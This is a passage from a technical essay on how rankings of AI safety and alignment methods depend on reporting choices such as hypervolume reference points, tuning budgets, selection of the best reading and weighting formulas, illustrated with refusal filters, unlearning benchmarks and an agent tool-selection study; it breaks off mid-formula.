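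Egele and colleagues prove that rescaling a metric leaves the Pareto front the same as long as it preserves the order of the values. Such rescaling can still change how the hypervolume ranks curves. Egele and colleagues call the hypervolume "extremely sensitive to poor problem scaling", while Guerreiro and colleagues write that scaling the metrics does not affect its ranking. Both statements can be true, for different kinds of scaling. Switching from percentages to fractions divides every area by the same number, so the ranking stays the same if the reference point changes units too. A logarithm changes some parts of the axis more than others, so it can change the ranking.

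A logarithmic axis also fails when a filter refuses no harmless requests in the test. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so such a filter would get an infinite score if it stopped even one attack.

### Reporting fewer settings

A's hypervolume of 945 depends on all four of its settings. If its developers report only the result at FRR 5%, its hypervolume falls to (25 − 5) × (60 − 25) = 700, less than B's 775. A reader would then rank A below B, even though A dominates B.

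This doesn't contradict Pareto compliance, because one point of A does not dominate the whole of B. Adding the 20% setting raises A to 785, barely above B, and adding the other two brings it back to 945. An extra measurement never lowers a hypervolume, so whoever tests more settings has an advantage.

Even with equal numbers of settings, their spacing affects the hypervolume. Between two measured settings, the calculation uses the ASR of the more lenient one. This lowers A's hypervolume more than C's because A's ASR falls more steeply. If the curves run straight between the measured settings, starting from the undefended model at FRR 0%, and stay flat beyond 20%, a very fine sweep would give hypervolumes of almost 1,047.5 for A, almost 1,030.5 for C and almost 890 for B. C's lead at a reference FRR of 25% was therefore an effect of the coarse sweep. A random mix of settings could also achieve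 the trade-offs on the straight lines, at least against attackers who try only once.

### Safety alignment papers that rank by hypervolume

Hypervolume is now common in work on multi-objective alignment, where a user or developer sets how much weight a model should give to goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each choice of weights gives one operating point. The scores usually come from reward models, which are separate models trained to predict human ratings. Higher scores are better, so the reference point is a pair of low scores.

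*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Alpaca-7B at eleven weightings, from harmlessness only to helpfulness only. Rewarded soups averages the parameters of two models, each trained for one goal. MOD combines the two models' predictions for the next token. GenARM leaves the base model unchanged and guides it with two reward models, and PARM does the same with a single reward model that takes the weighting as input. Lin and colleagues found that PARM had the largest hypervolume.

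*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) tested three of these methods again, along with its own method, CAGE. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) used the same base model and the same source of prompts, but the three older methods came out in the opposite order:

| Method | Hypervolume in the 2025 tests | Hypervolume in the 2026 tests |
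|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | – |
| MOD | 89.96 | 114.05 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 110.66 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 102.64 |
| CAGE | – | 261.26 |

The reference point may or may not explain the reversal. Lin and colleagues give the formula with a reference point z but don't state its value, and they show the operating points only in a plot, so a reader can't work out whether PARM would still lead with a different z. The tests also differed in answer length and number of prompts, with up to 1,024 tokens on about 1,500 prompts in 2025 and up to 512 tokens on 1,000 prompts in 2026. The 2026 plot covers helpfulness weights only from 0.1 to 0.8, which leaves out the ends of the range. The 2026 paper also describes MOD as combining parameters, which differs from the 2025 description, so the two papers may not have run the same method under that name.

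Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, do state their reference point. They take the worst score on each goal over all methods and all weightings, and subtract a tenth of the range of scores. Their own method, MAESTRO, trains one model to follow weights written in the prompt. These are its hypervolumes and those of four other methods, averaged over five random seeds:

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness |
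|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.790 | 5.540 | 0.923 |
| Bone soups | 9.475 | 6.976 | 1.470 |
| Rewards-in-context | 6.603 | 4.547 | 1.321 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 4.464 | 0.790 |
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 8.867 | 1.478 |

Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO has the outermost front on both pairs of assistant goals. A front that encloses all the others ranks first by hypervolume whatever the reference point. A different reference point could still change the lower ranks, as well as first place on the summarization task, where MAESTRO leads bone soups by 0.008 and its standard deviation across seeds is 0.111.

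Their rule also makes each method's score depend on which other methods are in the comparison. For the three filters, where lower is better, the rule adds a tenth of the range to the worst value, which puts the reference point at an FRR of 21.8% and an ASR of 54.2%. C then beats A by 724 to 664. Adding a fourth filter with a single setting, at an FRR of 30% and an ASR of 10%, raises the reference FRR to 32.8%. A now beats C by 1,172 to 1,145, even though neither has changed.

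Hypervolume also does not measure whether a method gives users the balance they ask for. Both papers therefore report a second number, the average weighted score at the requested weights. Panacea has the lowest hypervolume on summaries but the highest weighted score, 0.670 against 0.604 for MAESTRO. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GenARM is second on hypervolume and last on the weighted score.

Hypervolume can also measure the area or volume that only one method covers. With a reference FRR of 25%, the three filters together cover 1,040. Removing C reduces this by 95, removing A reduces it by 40, and removing B leaves it unchanged because A covers everything B does. *MoMHa* (2026) uses this measure to compare 15 ways of optimising a harness (the instructions and other files that surround a language model) on accuracy, safety and token use. Only four cover a non-trivial volume that no other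 variant covers. DSPy has the largest such volume, at 0.0104, and MoMHa has 0.0098.

A method that scores zero on this measure isn't necessarily poor, since another method may be only slightly better across the same trade-offs. In *MoMHa*, each variant's 12 points come from 12 different models, not from 12 settings. Using the same number of points for each variant is fair, but the hypervolume may depend mostly on the few strongest models.

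### Making the choices before the results

Researchers can prevent most of these problems by choosing the reference point and the axes before they see any results. For a safety filter, a sensible reference point combines the highest FRR an intended operator would accept with the undefended model's ASR. Using the undefended model's FRR instead would give every filter an area of zero, because a filter can only add refusals. *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, can use the base model's scores as the reference for its main results because it aims to improve on every goal. It uses early training scores for two other analyses, so the hypervolumes from its different analyses are not comparable.

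Researchers can set the reference point by a rule instead of using a fixed number. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) rescales both metrics and puts the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front, by at least a ninth of the range in its tests. The rule gives researchers less freedom to choose the point, but the point can still move when they add a new method to the comparison.

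Researchers who are unsure which reference point to use can report results for several. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picked its reference point for a traffic simulation after seeing where most of the results fell, which is a weakness. It then moved the point twice and four times as far out, and its method stayed ahead. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026), a study of optimisation algorithms, goes further. It runs the algorithm once with each of two reference points and measures both results against each point, so every comparison uses the same measure.

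Each method should also get the same number of settings over the same range of FRR. Using the same thresholds doesn't ensure this, because different filters' scores use different scales. Fairness researchers in the 2026 trade-off study used ten settings per curve, and Lee and colleagues used eleven weightings for each pair of goals.

Publishing the operating points helps most and takes almost no effort. Four settings need only eight numbers, which a reader can use to recompute the hypervolume for any reference point and axis, or to ignore it and look at the results at the FRR limit they care about.

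### Areas under the ROC curve and fixed-rate scores

The area under the ROC curve is an older summary, used for filters and other classifiers. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen target higher than a randomly chosen non-target, counting ties as half.

For the three filters, the height of the ROC curve is the catch rate, (60 − ASR) ÷ 60. The curve runs in straight lines from no filtering, through the measured settings, to blocking everything. A partial area stops at a chosen FRR, and dividing it by the largest area possible up to that FRR makes it easier to read. A fixed-rate score is just the catch rate at one FRR:

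| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full area under the ROC curve | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial area, FRR 0–5% | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Partial area, FRR 0–20% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Catch rate at FRR 5% | 58% | 42% | 70% |
| Catch rate at FRR 20% | 87% | 80% | 73% |

B and C have the same full area, although C catches 70% of attacks at FRR 5% and B only 42%. Four-fifths of the FRR axis lies beyond the strictest measured setting, in a range where few operators would run a filter. A partial area over the usable range is therefore much more informative, but it still requires choosing where to stop, as the hypervolume does.

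A fixed-rate score compares methods at the same limit. It is the easiest of these numbers to understand and the best one for an operator who knows which limit applies.

Friedrich and colleagues discuss the approximation ratio, which needs no reference point. For metrics where lower is better, it can be defined as the smallest factor δ such that, for every point on the Pareto front, the method has a setting at most δ times as bad on both metrics. Against the front of all twelve settings, A and C both have a ratio of 2, and B has 2.5. A's ASR is twice C's at FRR 2%, and C's is twice A's at FRR 20%. The tie reflects the crossing of their curves better than a narrow win for either filter would, but the ratio depends on which methods are used to build the front.

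For systems that can decline to answer, the risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong or harmful. The area under the curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Unlike the ROC curve, the risk–coverage curve depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a system uses filter A at FRR 5% and receives 1,000 requests. It answers every harmless request that the filter allows and refuses every attack that fails. If 100 requests are attacks, the system gives 855 harmless answers and 25 harmful ones, a risk of 2.8%. If 500 are attacks, it gives 475 harmless answers and 125 harmful ones, a risk of 20.8%. Two risk–coverage areas are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same mix of requests. The area can also be low because the base model makes few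 errors, even if the system is poor at choosing when to decline.

### Hand's objection to the area under the curve

In *Measuring Classifier Performance* (2009), David Hand argued that the area under the ROC curve weighs the two kinds of error differently for different classifiers. He considered operators who know how bad each error is and set the threshold to minimise their total loss. The best threshold for an operator then depends on how bad one error is relative to the other. Averaging over thresholds therefore means averaging over these relative severities, and the classifier's scores determine how much weight each one gets.

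Filter A's 5% setting is the best of its four for an operator who thinks a point of FRR is between 2 and 5 times as bad as a point of ASR. Filter C's 5% setting is best for an operator who thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.67 times as bad. The same part of the FRR axis therefore corresponds to very different priorities for different filters. Hand proposed the H measure, which instead averages each classifier's smallest possible loss over one fixed distribution of priorities, used for all classifiers.

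Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the problem comes from assuming that every operator picks the best threshold. If operators ignore costs when choosing thresholds, for example by picking one of the test scores at random, the area is the same simple function of the expected loss for every classifier. Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos answered in 2013 that this way of choosing thresholds is rarely, if ever, appropriate. They also argued that the problem exists whether or not the area is interpreted in terms of costs.

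The objection is strong when operators minimise a weighted loss, and a fixed distribution of weights is then the better choice. But many operators of safety filters set a limit on false refusals. For them, the full area is the average catch rate over all limits from 0% to 100%, weighted the same way for every filter. This average gives a limit of 90% as much influence as a limit of 5%. A partial area corrects that without requiring weights for the different errors.

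## Choosing which point to report after seeing the results

Researchers who measure a whole sweep often publish only one setting from it, usually chosen after seeing all the results. This can mislead readers, because the researcher can compare methods at settings with very different guardrail values or pick the setting that scored best by luck.

### Pairing unlike points

Filter A's curve dominates filter B's, yet B has the lower ASR in six of the sixteen pairings of their settings. If the measurements are exact and the researcher publishes both metrics, none of these pairs will show B as better on both, because B has the higher FRR in all six.

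The same is true of any two methods if one curve dominates the other. Suppose A's curve dominates B's, but B's published point seems to dominate A's. A must have another setting that dominates B's point, and therefore A's published point too. So this can only happen if the researcher published a setting of A that is off A's own Pareto front.

B can therefore look like the dominating method only if results are hidden, coarsened or noisy. A paper can leave out the FRR, run A only at a bad setting, or report FRR so coarsely that 5% and 20% look the same. Noise can make B look dominant even when the paper omits nothing.

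### The lowest of twenty readings

Suppose a developer writes twenty versions of a safety prompt. All of them have a true ASR of 25% and the same FRR, and the developer tests each on its own 200 attacks. The standard error of each measured ASR is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

Let X be the number of successful attacks against one version. The lowest of the twenty counts is at least k only if all twenty counts are at least k. The tests are independent, so the probability of this is P(X ≥ k)²⁰. Adding these probabilities over all k gives the expected lowest count, and dividing by 200 turns it into a rate:

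E[lowest ASR] = (1/200) Σₖ P(X ≥ k)²⁰, for k from 1 to 200.

A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer with less work. The lowest of twenty independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the expected lowest reading is 25 − 1.87 × 3.06 ≈ 19.3%. It falls further as the developer tries more versions:

| Versions tried | Expected lowest measured ASR |
|---|---|
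| 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% |
| 5 | 21.4% |
| 10 | 20.3% |
| 20 | 19.3% |
| 50 | 18.1% |
| 100 | 17.3% |

A single version has about a 6% chance of a reading of 20% or lower, but with twenty versions, the chance that at least one gets such a reading is about 70%. Even an honest developer can end up reporting such a reading by keeping the version that measured best and reporting the same measurement used to choose it.

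If a rival prompt with the same true ASR and FRR is measured only once, the new prompt's reported ASR will be 5.7 points lower on average. Because the two FRRs match, the new prompt will appear to dominate an equally good one. Fresh tests of the chosen version would average an ASR of 25%.

The calculation assumes independent errors. Developers usually test every version on the same attacks, and an attack that defeats one wording often defeats the others. If each pair of readings has correlation ρ, we can split each error into a part that all versions share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every reading up or down together, so choosing among them gains nothing from it. Only the separate part matters, and its standard error is smaller by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

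E[lowest ASR] ≈ 25 − 5.7 × √(1 − ρ).

The expected lowest reading is 21.0% at ρ = 0.5 and 22.4% at ρ = 0.8. For two versions with an ASR of 25%, a correlation of 0.8 means their results differ on 7.5% of attacks, or 15 out of 200. Luck therefore lowers the best reading much less among twenty nearly identical versions than among twenty unrelated ones. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but the measurement used to select it still tends to understate its ASR.

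Xiaoyi Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) gives a real example from capability training. Li trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, with five random seeds each. On school mathematics problems, the best variant scored 53.9% and the original 49.8%. Taken alone, that difference has a p-value of 0.013. But Li compared 19 variants with the original, and if all were equally good and the comparisons independent, at least one p-value this small would occur about 22% of the time. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. This lowers the limit to 0.0026, and the best variant's p-value is above it. That variant may still be better than the original, since the correction is strict and five seeds are few.

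### A tuned method against an untuned baseline

Trying more settings also produces real improvements, because some settings are better than others. If researchers tune a new method over many settings but run the older one at its default, the new method may lead only because of the tuning. Testing on new data removes the part of the lead due to luck, but not the part due to tuning.

This is an old complaint. *FairPrep* (2019) found that an earlier comparison of fairness methods had tuned those methods but left the learning algorithms underneath them at their defaults. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that researchers who propose a training algorithm have total control over its baselines and can handicap them by accident. They may, for example, choose a learning-rate schedule that suits the new algorithm without knowing how well it suits the old one. (The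 learning rate sets the size of each training step.)

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, show how much difference this can make. They studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts a model by training small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Many papers have proposed variants of LoRA and reported large gains. Of 64 such papers, 46 used a fixed learning rate. Lee, Ko and colleagues tuned it separately for plain LoRA and nine variants. These are some of their accuracies on mathematics problems for Gemma-3-1B, with a batch size of 64, for plain LoRA and for PiSSA, a variant that starts the matrices from the main components of the model's own parameters:

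| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

At the lowest of these learning rates, PiSSA's accuracy is 1.5 times LoRA's. At the highest, LoRA leads by more than four points. At each method's best rate, the two differ by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. On another model, Qwen3-0.6B, the best results of all ten methods lie within 0.84 points of each other. Each of these best results was picked from several, but every method gets that advantage. These small gaps may not hold for every variant. Lee, Ko and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose developers reported a lead of about 2% even after a learning-rate sweep.

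Equal tuning sometimes shrinks a gain without removing it. Developers of new rules for updating a model's parameters had claimed that their rules train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard rule. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) compared these rules with a well-tuned baseline and found that the best were 1.4 times as fast on small models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

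Unlearning has a similar problem. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that five of eight earlier benchmarks for models that read text and images used one shared configuration for every unlearning method. When they compared two methods, KL Min and RMU, on one such model, RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. Using the same settings for every method therefore doesn't mean they are equally well tuned.

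Chew and colleagues then searched for the best settings for each of nine methods. GADiff and SCRUB, two of the oldest and simplest, performed best, ahead of the newer MANU, which had beaten GADiff on an earlier benchmark. Tuning may not fully explain the change in order, because the new benchmark also uses held-out questions, and real knowledge instead of invented facts. The ranking also depends on one formula, average retention minus average score on the material to forget. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, GADiff ranks first even though the model's accuracy on one type of question about material to keep fell from 72% to 48%.

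### Results as a function of tuning effort

Readers can judge a claimed gain better if they know how much tuning went into it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best result on validation data (data kept apart for choosing settings) as a function of the number of settings tried. If the researcher draws settings at random and V is the accuracy of one trial, the expected best of n trials is estimated as

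Ê[best of n] = Σᵥ v × ( P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ ),

where P̂ is the share of observed trials that satisfy the condition. The bracket is the probability that the best of n trials equals v. With three observed accuracies of 30%, 35% and 40%, the best of two is 40% with probability 5/9, 35% with probability 3/9 and 30% with probability 1/9, so its expected value is 37.2%. The calculation needs no new experiments because it reuses trials that the researcher has already run.

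Dodge and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort film reviews by sentiment, a simple logistic regression and a convolutional neural network, and tried 50 random settings of each. The network's best accuracy was higher, 40.5% against 39.8%. But with fewer than ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy, so which classifier is better depends on how many settings the user can try.

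They also estimated how many trials it would take to match the results in the earlier paper that introduced the DGEM model. A simple word-overlap baseline needed two trials and DGEM needed 20, which suggests that the original researchers tuned their own model more. With more trials, all the models beat their published results, and which model did best depended on the number of trials. Few papers gave readers enough information to notice such differences. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings they had tried.

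Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, replied that the estimate is biased and usually too low, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which wastes a draw. With the three trials above, the possible pairs of different trials have best results of 35%, 40% and 40%. Their average is 38.3%, higher than the formula's 37.2%. Tang and colleagues derive an unbiased alternative, which matters most when n is close to the number of trials run.

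For a safety method, the same curve can show the lowest ASR within an FRR limit. A trial that exceeds the limit counts as having the undefended ASR. Even for the twenty equivalent safety prompts, the curve would fall from 25% to about 19% by chance alone, so a researcher should also report how the chosen setting performs on new attacks.

### What each safeguard leaves open

Researchers can remove the bias from picking the luckiest result by choosing a setting on validation data and measuring only that setting on test data. This protection weakens if they keep returning to the same test data. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training image classifiers to resist attacks, warns that repeated tuning can overfit the test data even when researchers keep validation data separate.

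The validation metric can also be a poor guide to which settings are best. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that the DPO settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on later benchmarks. Good settings for one training dataset also didn't carry over to another. A baseline that uses its original paper's settings on new data may therefore be badly tuned, even though using those settings looks neutral.

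In unlearning, the choice of metric can change which method ranks first. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, tunes each method on a combination of how little the model remembers and how useful it remains. When it also ranks methods on these two scores alone, a method called GradDiff comes first because it easily forgets too much, which a privacy score would penalise. The benchmark allows tuning on the data to be forgotten, since the task is to remove those data. This is reasonable for a leaked password but a mistake if the model should forget a person or a landmark, because Chew and colleagues found that forgetting on the training images often fails to extend to new images of the same subject.

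Fixing thresholds before the test stops a researcher from adjusting them afterward to get a better result. But two methods with equal FRRs on validation data may have FRRs of 4% and 6% on the test, so their ASRs are no longer compared at the same FRR. Readers also can't tell from fixed thresholds whether the researcher chose a weak baseline or ran several tests and published only one.

Giving every method the same tuning budget can still be unfair. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tried 100 configurations of every method, with five seeds each. These covered ten learning rates for gradient ascent, up to 0.0001, but only two for another method, GD, up to 0.00002, because the rest of GD's budget went to a third setting. If GD works best at a higher rate, this search would miss it. Dodge and colleagues also warn that equal numbers of trials need not be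 fair, since methods differ in how much computation they need and in how well researchers already know where to look. In their test on reviews, one trial took 39 seconds for the neural network and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression, so ten trials of the network took as long as about 250 of logistic regression.

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by tuning the baseline more than their own method. In *SORA*, the researchers kept one set of settings for their own method on all datasets and adjusted the baselines, spending at least as much time on many of them as on their own method. Extra tuning can't explain a method's win under these conditions, though a loss is less informative.

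Publishing every point lets readers make their own matched comparisons. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) ran each unlearning method with a range of settings (exactly nine runs per method on one benchmark) and reported the Pareto front over all of them. Reporting the whole front prevents the researcher from pairing convenient points, but the front still selects the best readings. If several settings are truly equal, those that measured best by chance will be on the front, and a method with more runs tends to have a better-looking front. Measuring the points on the front again with new data would remove this bias, but it would not reveal runs that the researcher left out.

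### Choosing tools for an AI agent

Jiapeng Li applied several of these safeguards in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (September 2026) but still had to reverse one of the paper's claims. The working paper, which has one author and has not been peer reviewed, studies how an AI agent should choose among tool calls, such as reading one record or exporting a whole collection. Some permitted calls are still unsafe, such as closing a support ticket without current approval.

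Li compared a direct selector, which predicts the outcome of each call from past logs, with a doubly robust (DR) selector, which also corrects those predictions using the outcomes in the logs. Each has a conservative version that acts only if the logs contain at least five similar cases and the predicted value is high enough. The conservative versions have two settings, a penalty for uncertain predictions and a threshold for acting, with 15 possible combinations. Li chose among these using separate calibration data, then tested on 2,000 new tasks in each of five runs. Li admits that this procedure does not guarantee an improvement, since it picks the best of several uncertain estimates.

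In the main test, where the agent's information about approvals was sometimes wrong, the results were:

| Selector | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed | Unsafe outcomes, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 73.1% | 57.8% | 0.50% |
| DR | 74.1% | 57.9% | 0.81% |
| Conservative direct | 43.9% | 37.8% | 0.62% |
| Conservative DR | 43.1% | 37.6% | 0.88% |

Each ordinary selector dominates its conservative version on completed tasks and unsafe outcomes. The differences in unsafe outcomes are only about ten cases in 10,000 tasks, so they could be due to chance, but the conservative versions attempt far fewer tasks and are not measurably safer. Li says the conservative versions show neither a steady reduction in risk nor dominance at matched coverage (the share of tasks attempted).

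The table allows a rough comparison at equal coverage. If the direct selector skipped 40% of its attempts at random, its coverage would fall to 43.9%, the same as the conservative version's. It would then complete about 34.7% of tasks and cause unsafe outcomes in 0.30%. The conservative version completes 3 percentage points more tasks but causes twice as many unsafe outcomes, so neither is better on both measures. A developer who wanted a safer agent would do better with random skipping than with the conservative rule. A proper comparison would raise the direct selector's threshold until coverage matched, and Li recommends specifying such a test before collecting new test data.

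Li also published a threshold sweep for the conservative DR selector, with the thresholds fixed before the test, and describes it as a set of sampled points rather than a proven Pareto front. Publishing the sweep is good practice because readers can see the results at other thresholds.

None of these precautions caught a weak baseline. Besides choosing tools, both approaches can estimate how well a selector would perform before anyone uses it. In the first version of the study, DR had the smaller average error in every condition. But the direct method had subtracted each call's listed fee, even though refused calls cost nothing, while DR learned from the actual total. Li then ran new tests in which the direct method also used the actual totals. With simple linear models, its error fell from 0.087 to 0.014, about half of DR's 0.027. DR still had the smaller error when conditions changed between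 training and testing (0.023 against 0.095). The new baseline also differs in form from the old one, so the costs may not explain the whole reversal.

After running a later test on public data, Li noticed that every task with only one candidate tool was one where the right choice was not to act. Leaving those tasks out lowered the direct selector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on tasks that need a tool call and tasks that don't) from 81.9% to 76.8%. The direct selector still came first, but DR fell from just above a third method to about two points below it. Li labels this analysis as added after the runs.

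## How weights and scales change a ranking

Even when researchers report every operating point honestly, which method ranks first can depend on the formula that combines the two metrics. Some changes of scale, however, don't affect the ranking.

### What rescaling cannot change

Suppose a researcher replaces each FRR f with g(f) and each ASR a with h(a), where g and h are strictly increasing, for example by switching to fractions or taking logarithms of positive rates. Because f₁ ≤ f₂ exactly when g(f₁) ≤ g(f₂), and likewise for a and h, one point dominates another after the change exactly when it did before.

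If A's curve dominates B's, A's best score is at least as high as B's under any score S that never falls when either metric improves. To see why, let b be B's best point under S. Some point p on A's curve dominates b, so A's best score ≥ S(p) ≥ S(b).

A combined score therefore can't put the worse of two such methods first if each method runs at its own best setting under that score. It can do so at other settings. Take the weighted score

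S = w(1 − ASR) + (1 − w)(1 − FRR),

and compare filter A at FRR 5% (ASR 25%) with filter B at FRR 20% (ASR 12%). A scores 95 − 20w and B scores 80 + 8w, so A wins until w passes 0.54. At w = 0.7, B leads by 85.6 to 81.0. An operator with that weight should still choose A, because A at FRR 20% scores 88.4.

### The same two points under other formulas

| Score | A at FRR 5% | B at FRR 20% | A's best setting |
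|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.0 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| 0.7 on ASR | 81.0 | 85.6 | 88.4 |
| Equal weights, ASR reduction as a share of 60% | 76.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Harmonic mean of 1 − ASR and 1 − FRR | 83.82 | 83.81 | 87.4 |
| Points of ASR removed per point of FRR | 7.0 | 2.4 | 10.0 |

In the third row, the researcher divides each filter's ASR reduction by the undefended model's ASR of 60%. This makes each point of ASR count 1.67 times as much as before, which is the same as raising w from 0.5 to 0.625, so B overtakes A. The ranking changes even though the division looks like a neutral adjustment for the baseline and doesn't affect which filters dominate others.

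The harmonic mean of x and y is 2xy ÷ (x + y), which is low whenever either number is low. A's two numbers are further apart than B's, so using the harmonic mean removes nearly all of A's lead. Its clear advantage is that a filter that blocks everything, with an ASR of 0% and an FRR of 100%, scores zero instead of the 50 it gets under equal weights.

The ratio in the last row favours very lenient settings. A scores best at an FRR of 2%, where it still lets through 40% of attacks. A filter that cut the share of attacks getting through by three percentage points at an FRR of 0.1% would score 30, higher than any setting of the three filters.

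### Coarse guardrails

The first result requires strictly increasing functions. Rounding, which isn't strictly increasing, can make one method falsely appear to dominate another, though it can't reverse a real dominance. For example, if a paper reports only whether the FRR is "at most 20%", A at 5% and B at 20% both pass, and B appears to dominate A because B's ASR is lower.

A test that is too easy to register the damage has the same effect. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, give results for Qwen2.5-7B that show this well. They compare their own method, ASGuard, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, here with refusals making up 30% of the examples:

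| Method | ASR | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard but harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 51% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| SFT, 30% refusals | 0% | 74.1% | 98.5% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 74.0% | 70.5% |

SFT dominates ASGuard when MMLU is the only guardrail metric. But the SFT model refuses nearly every harmless prompt in the last column, and its MMLU score barely reflects this.

### Scores that depend on the other methods

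Many benchmarks put their metrics on a common scale by min–max normalisation. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build prediction models, gives the usual formula,

score = (x − worst) ÷ (best − worst),

after changing signs so that higher is better. The best entry on each metric gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The exchange rate between metrics therefore depends on which methods are in the table.

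When only A at 5% and B at 20% are compared, each filter scores 1 on one metric and 0 on the other, so they tie. Adding the undefended model puts A ahead, 0.74 to 0.50. If the third entry is instead a very strict filter, with an FRR of 60% and an ASR of 10%, B leads 0.80 to 0.50.

Ranking the methods on each metric and averaging the ranks removes the problem of scale. *What are the best systems?* (2022) found in a synthetic test that doubling the scores on one task badly disrupted a ranking by average score but didn't change a ranking built from ranks. But ranks ignore the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30.

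They also don't remove the dependence on other methods. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that leaderboards such as HELM summarise models by their mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats. When only A at FRR 5% and B at FRR 20% are compared, each has a mean win rate of 50%. Adding filter C at FRR 2% (ASR 20%) lowers A's mean win rate to 25% but leaves B's at 50%, because C beats A on both metrics and B on only one.

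### Plot axes

Readers often judge a trade-off by eye, so the axes act like weights. On linear axes with the same scale, A and B are 15 points apart in FRR (5% and 20%) and 13 points apart in ASR, so the two gaps look about equal. On logarithmic axes, the FRR gap looks nearly twice as large as the ASR gap, which makes A look better. A bar chart whose ASR axis starts at 10% makes B look better, because A's bar is 7.5 times as tall as B's even though A's ASR is only about twice as high.

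None of this changes which points dominate which. Leaving some operating points outside the axis range is worse, because the reader can't compare them at all.

### The NeurIPS unlearning competition

In 2023, 1,121 teams entered a competition to make an age-guessing model forget some of the people whose photographs it had learned from. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe how the organisers scored the entries:

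final score = F × (accuracy on data to keep ÷ R₁) × (accuracy on test data ÷ R₂).

R₁ and R₂ are the accuracies of a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten photographs, and F measures forgetting. For each photograph, the organisers estimated how well an attacker could tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. They sorted these estimates, called ε, into bins of width 0.5, and each bin earned half as many points as the next better one. F is the average number of points.

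With a product, unlike a weighted sum, dividing by R₁ and R₂ can't change the ranking, because it multiplies every entry's score by the same number. But a product still weights its factors, because the same proportional change in any of the three has the same effect on the score. An entry that does one bin better on every photograph doubles its F, enough to offset losing half its test accuracy, and few people who use an age-guessing model would accept that trade.

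Someone who cared more about accuracy could square the two accuracy ratios, which can change the ranking. For example, under the competition's formula, an invented entry A with an F of 0.80 and both ratios at 0.90 scores 0.648, and beats an invented entry B with an F of 0.65 and both ratios at 0.99, which scores 0.637. With the ratios squared, B wins by 0.624 to 0.525.

The choice also affected real entries. The method with the best F resets 99% of the model's weights before retraining it, and it lost more of its score to the accuracy terms than any other method Triantafillou and colleagues analysed. They found the ranking was stable under several ways of estimating F that take less compute, but those checks don't vary the balance between forgetting and accuracy. They say the best way to combine the measures is still an open question.

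The organisers also limited running time to roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes. This guardrail is coarse, since an entry gained nothing by being faster than the limit, but it is sensible because the aim was only to be much faster than retraining.

### ASGuard's overall score

ASGuard defends against an attack that rewrites a harmful request in the past tense. It finds the parts of the model that the attack relies on, weakens them temporarily, and trains the model to refuse in that state. Park and colleagues rank it against other methods by

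Overall = ½ (ASR reduction in points + R),

where R is the average of three numbers, expressed as a percentage:

- the gain in toxic prompts refused, divided by the largest gain possible from the untreated model;
- 1 minus the rise in harmless prompts refused, divided by the largest rise possible;
- 1 minus the proportional change in MMLU.

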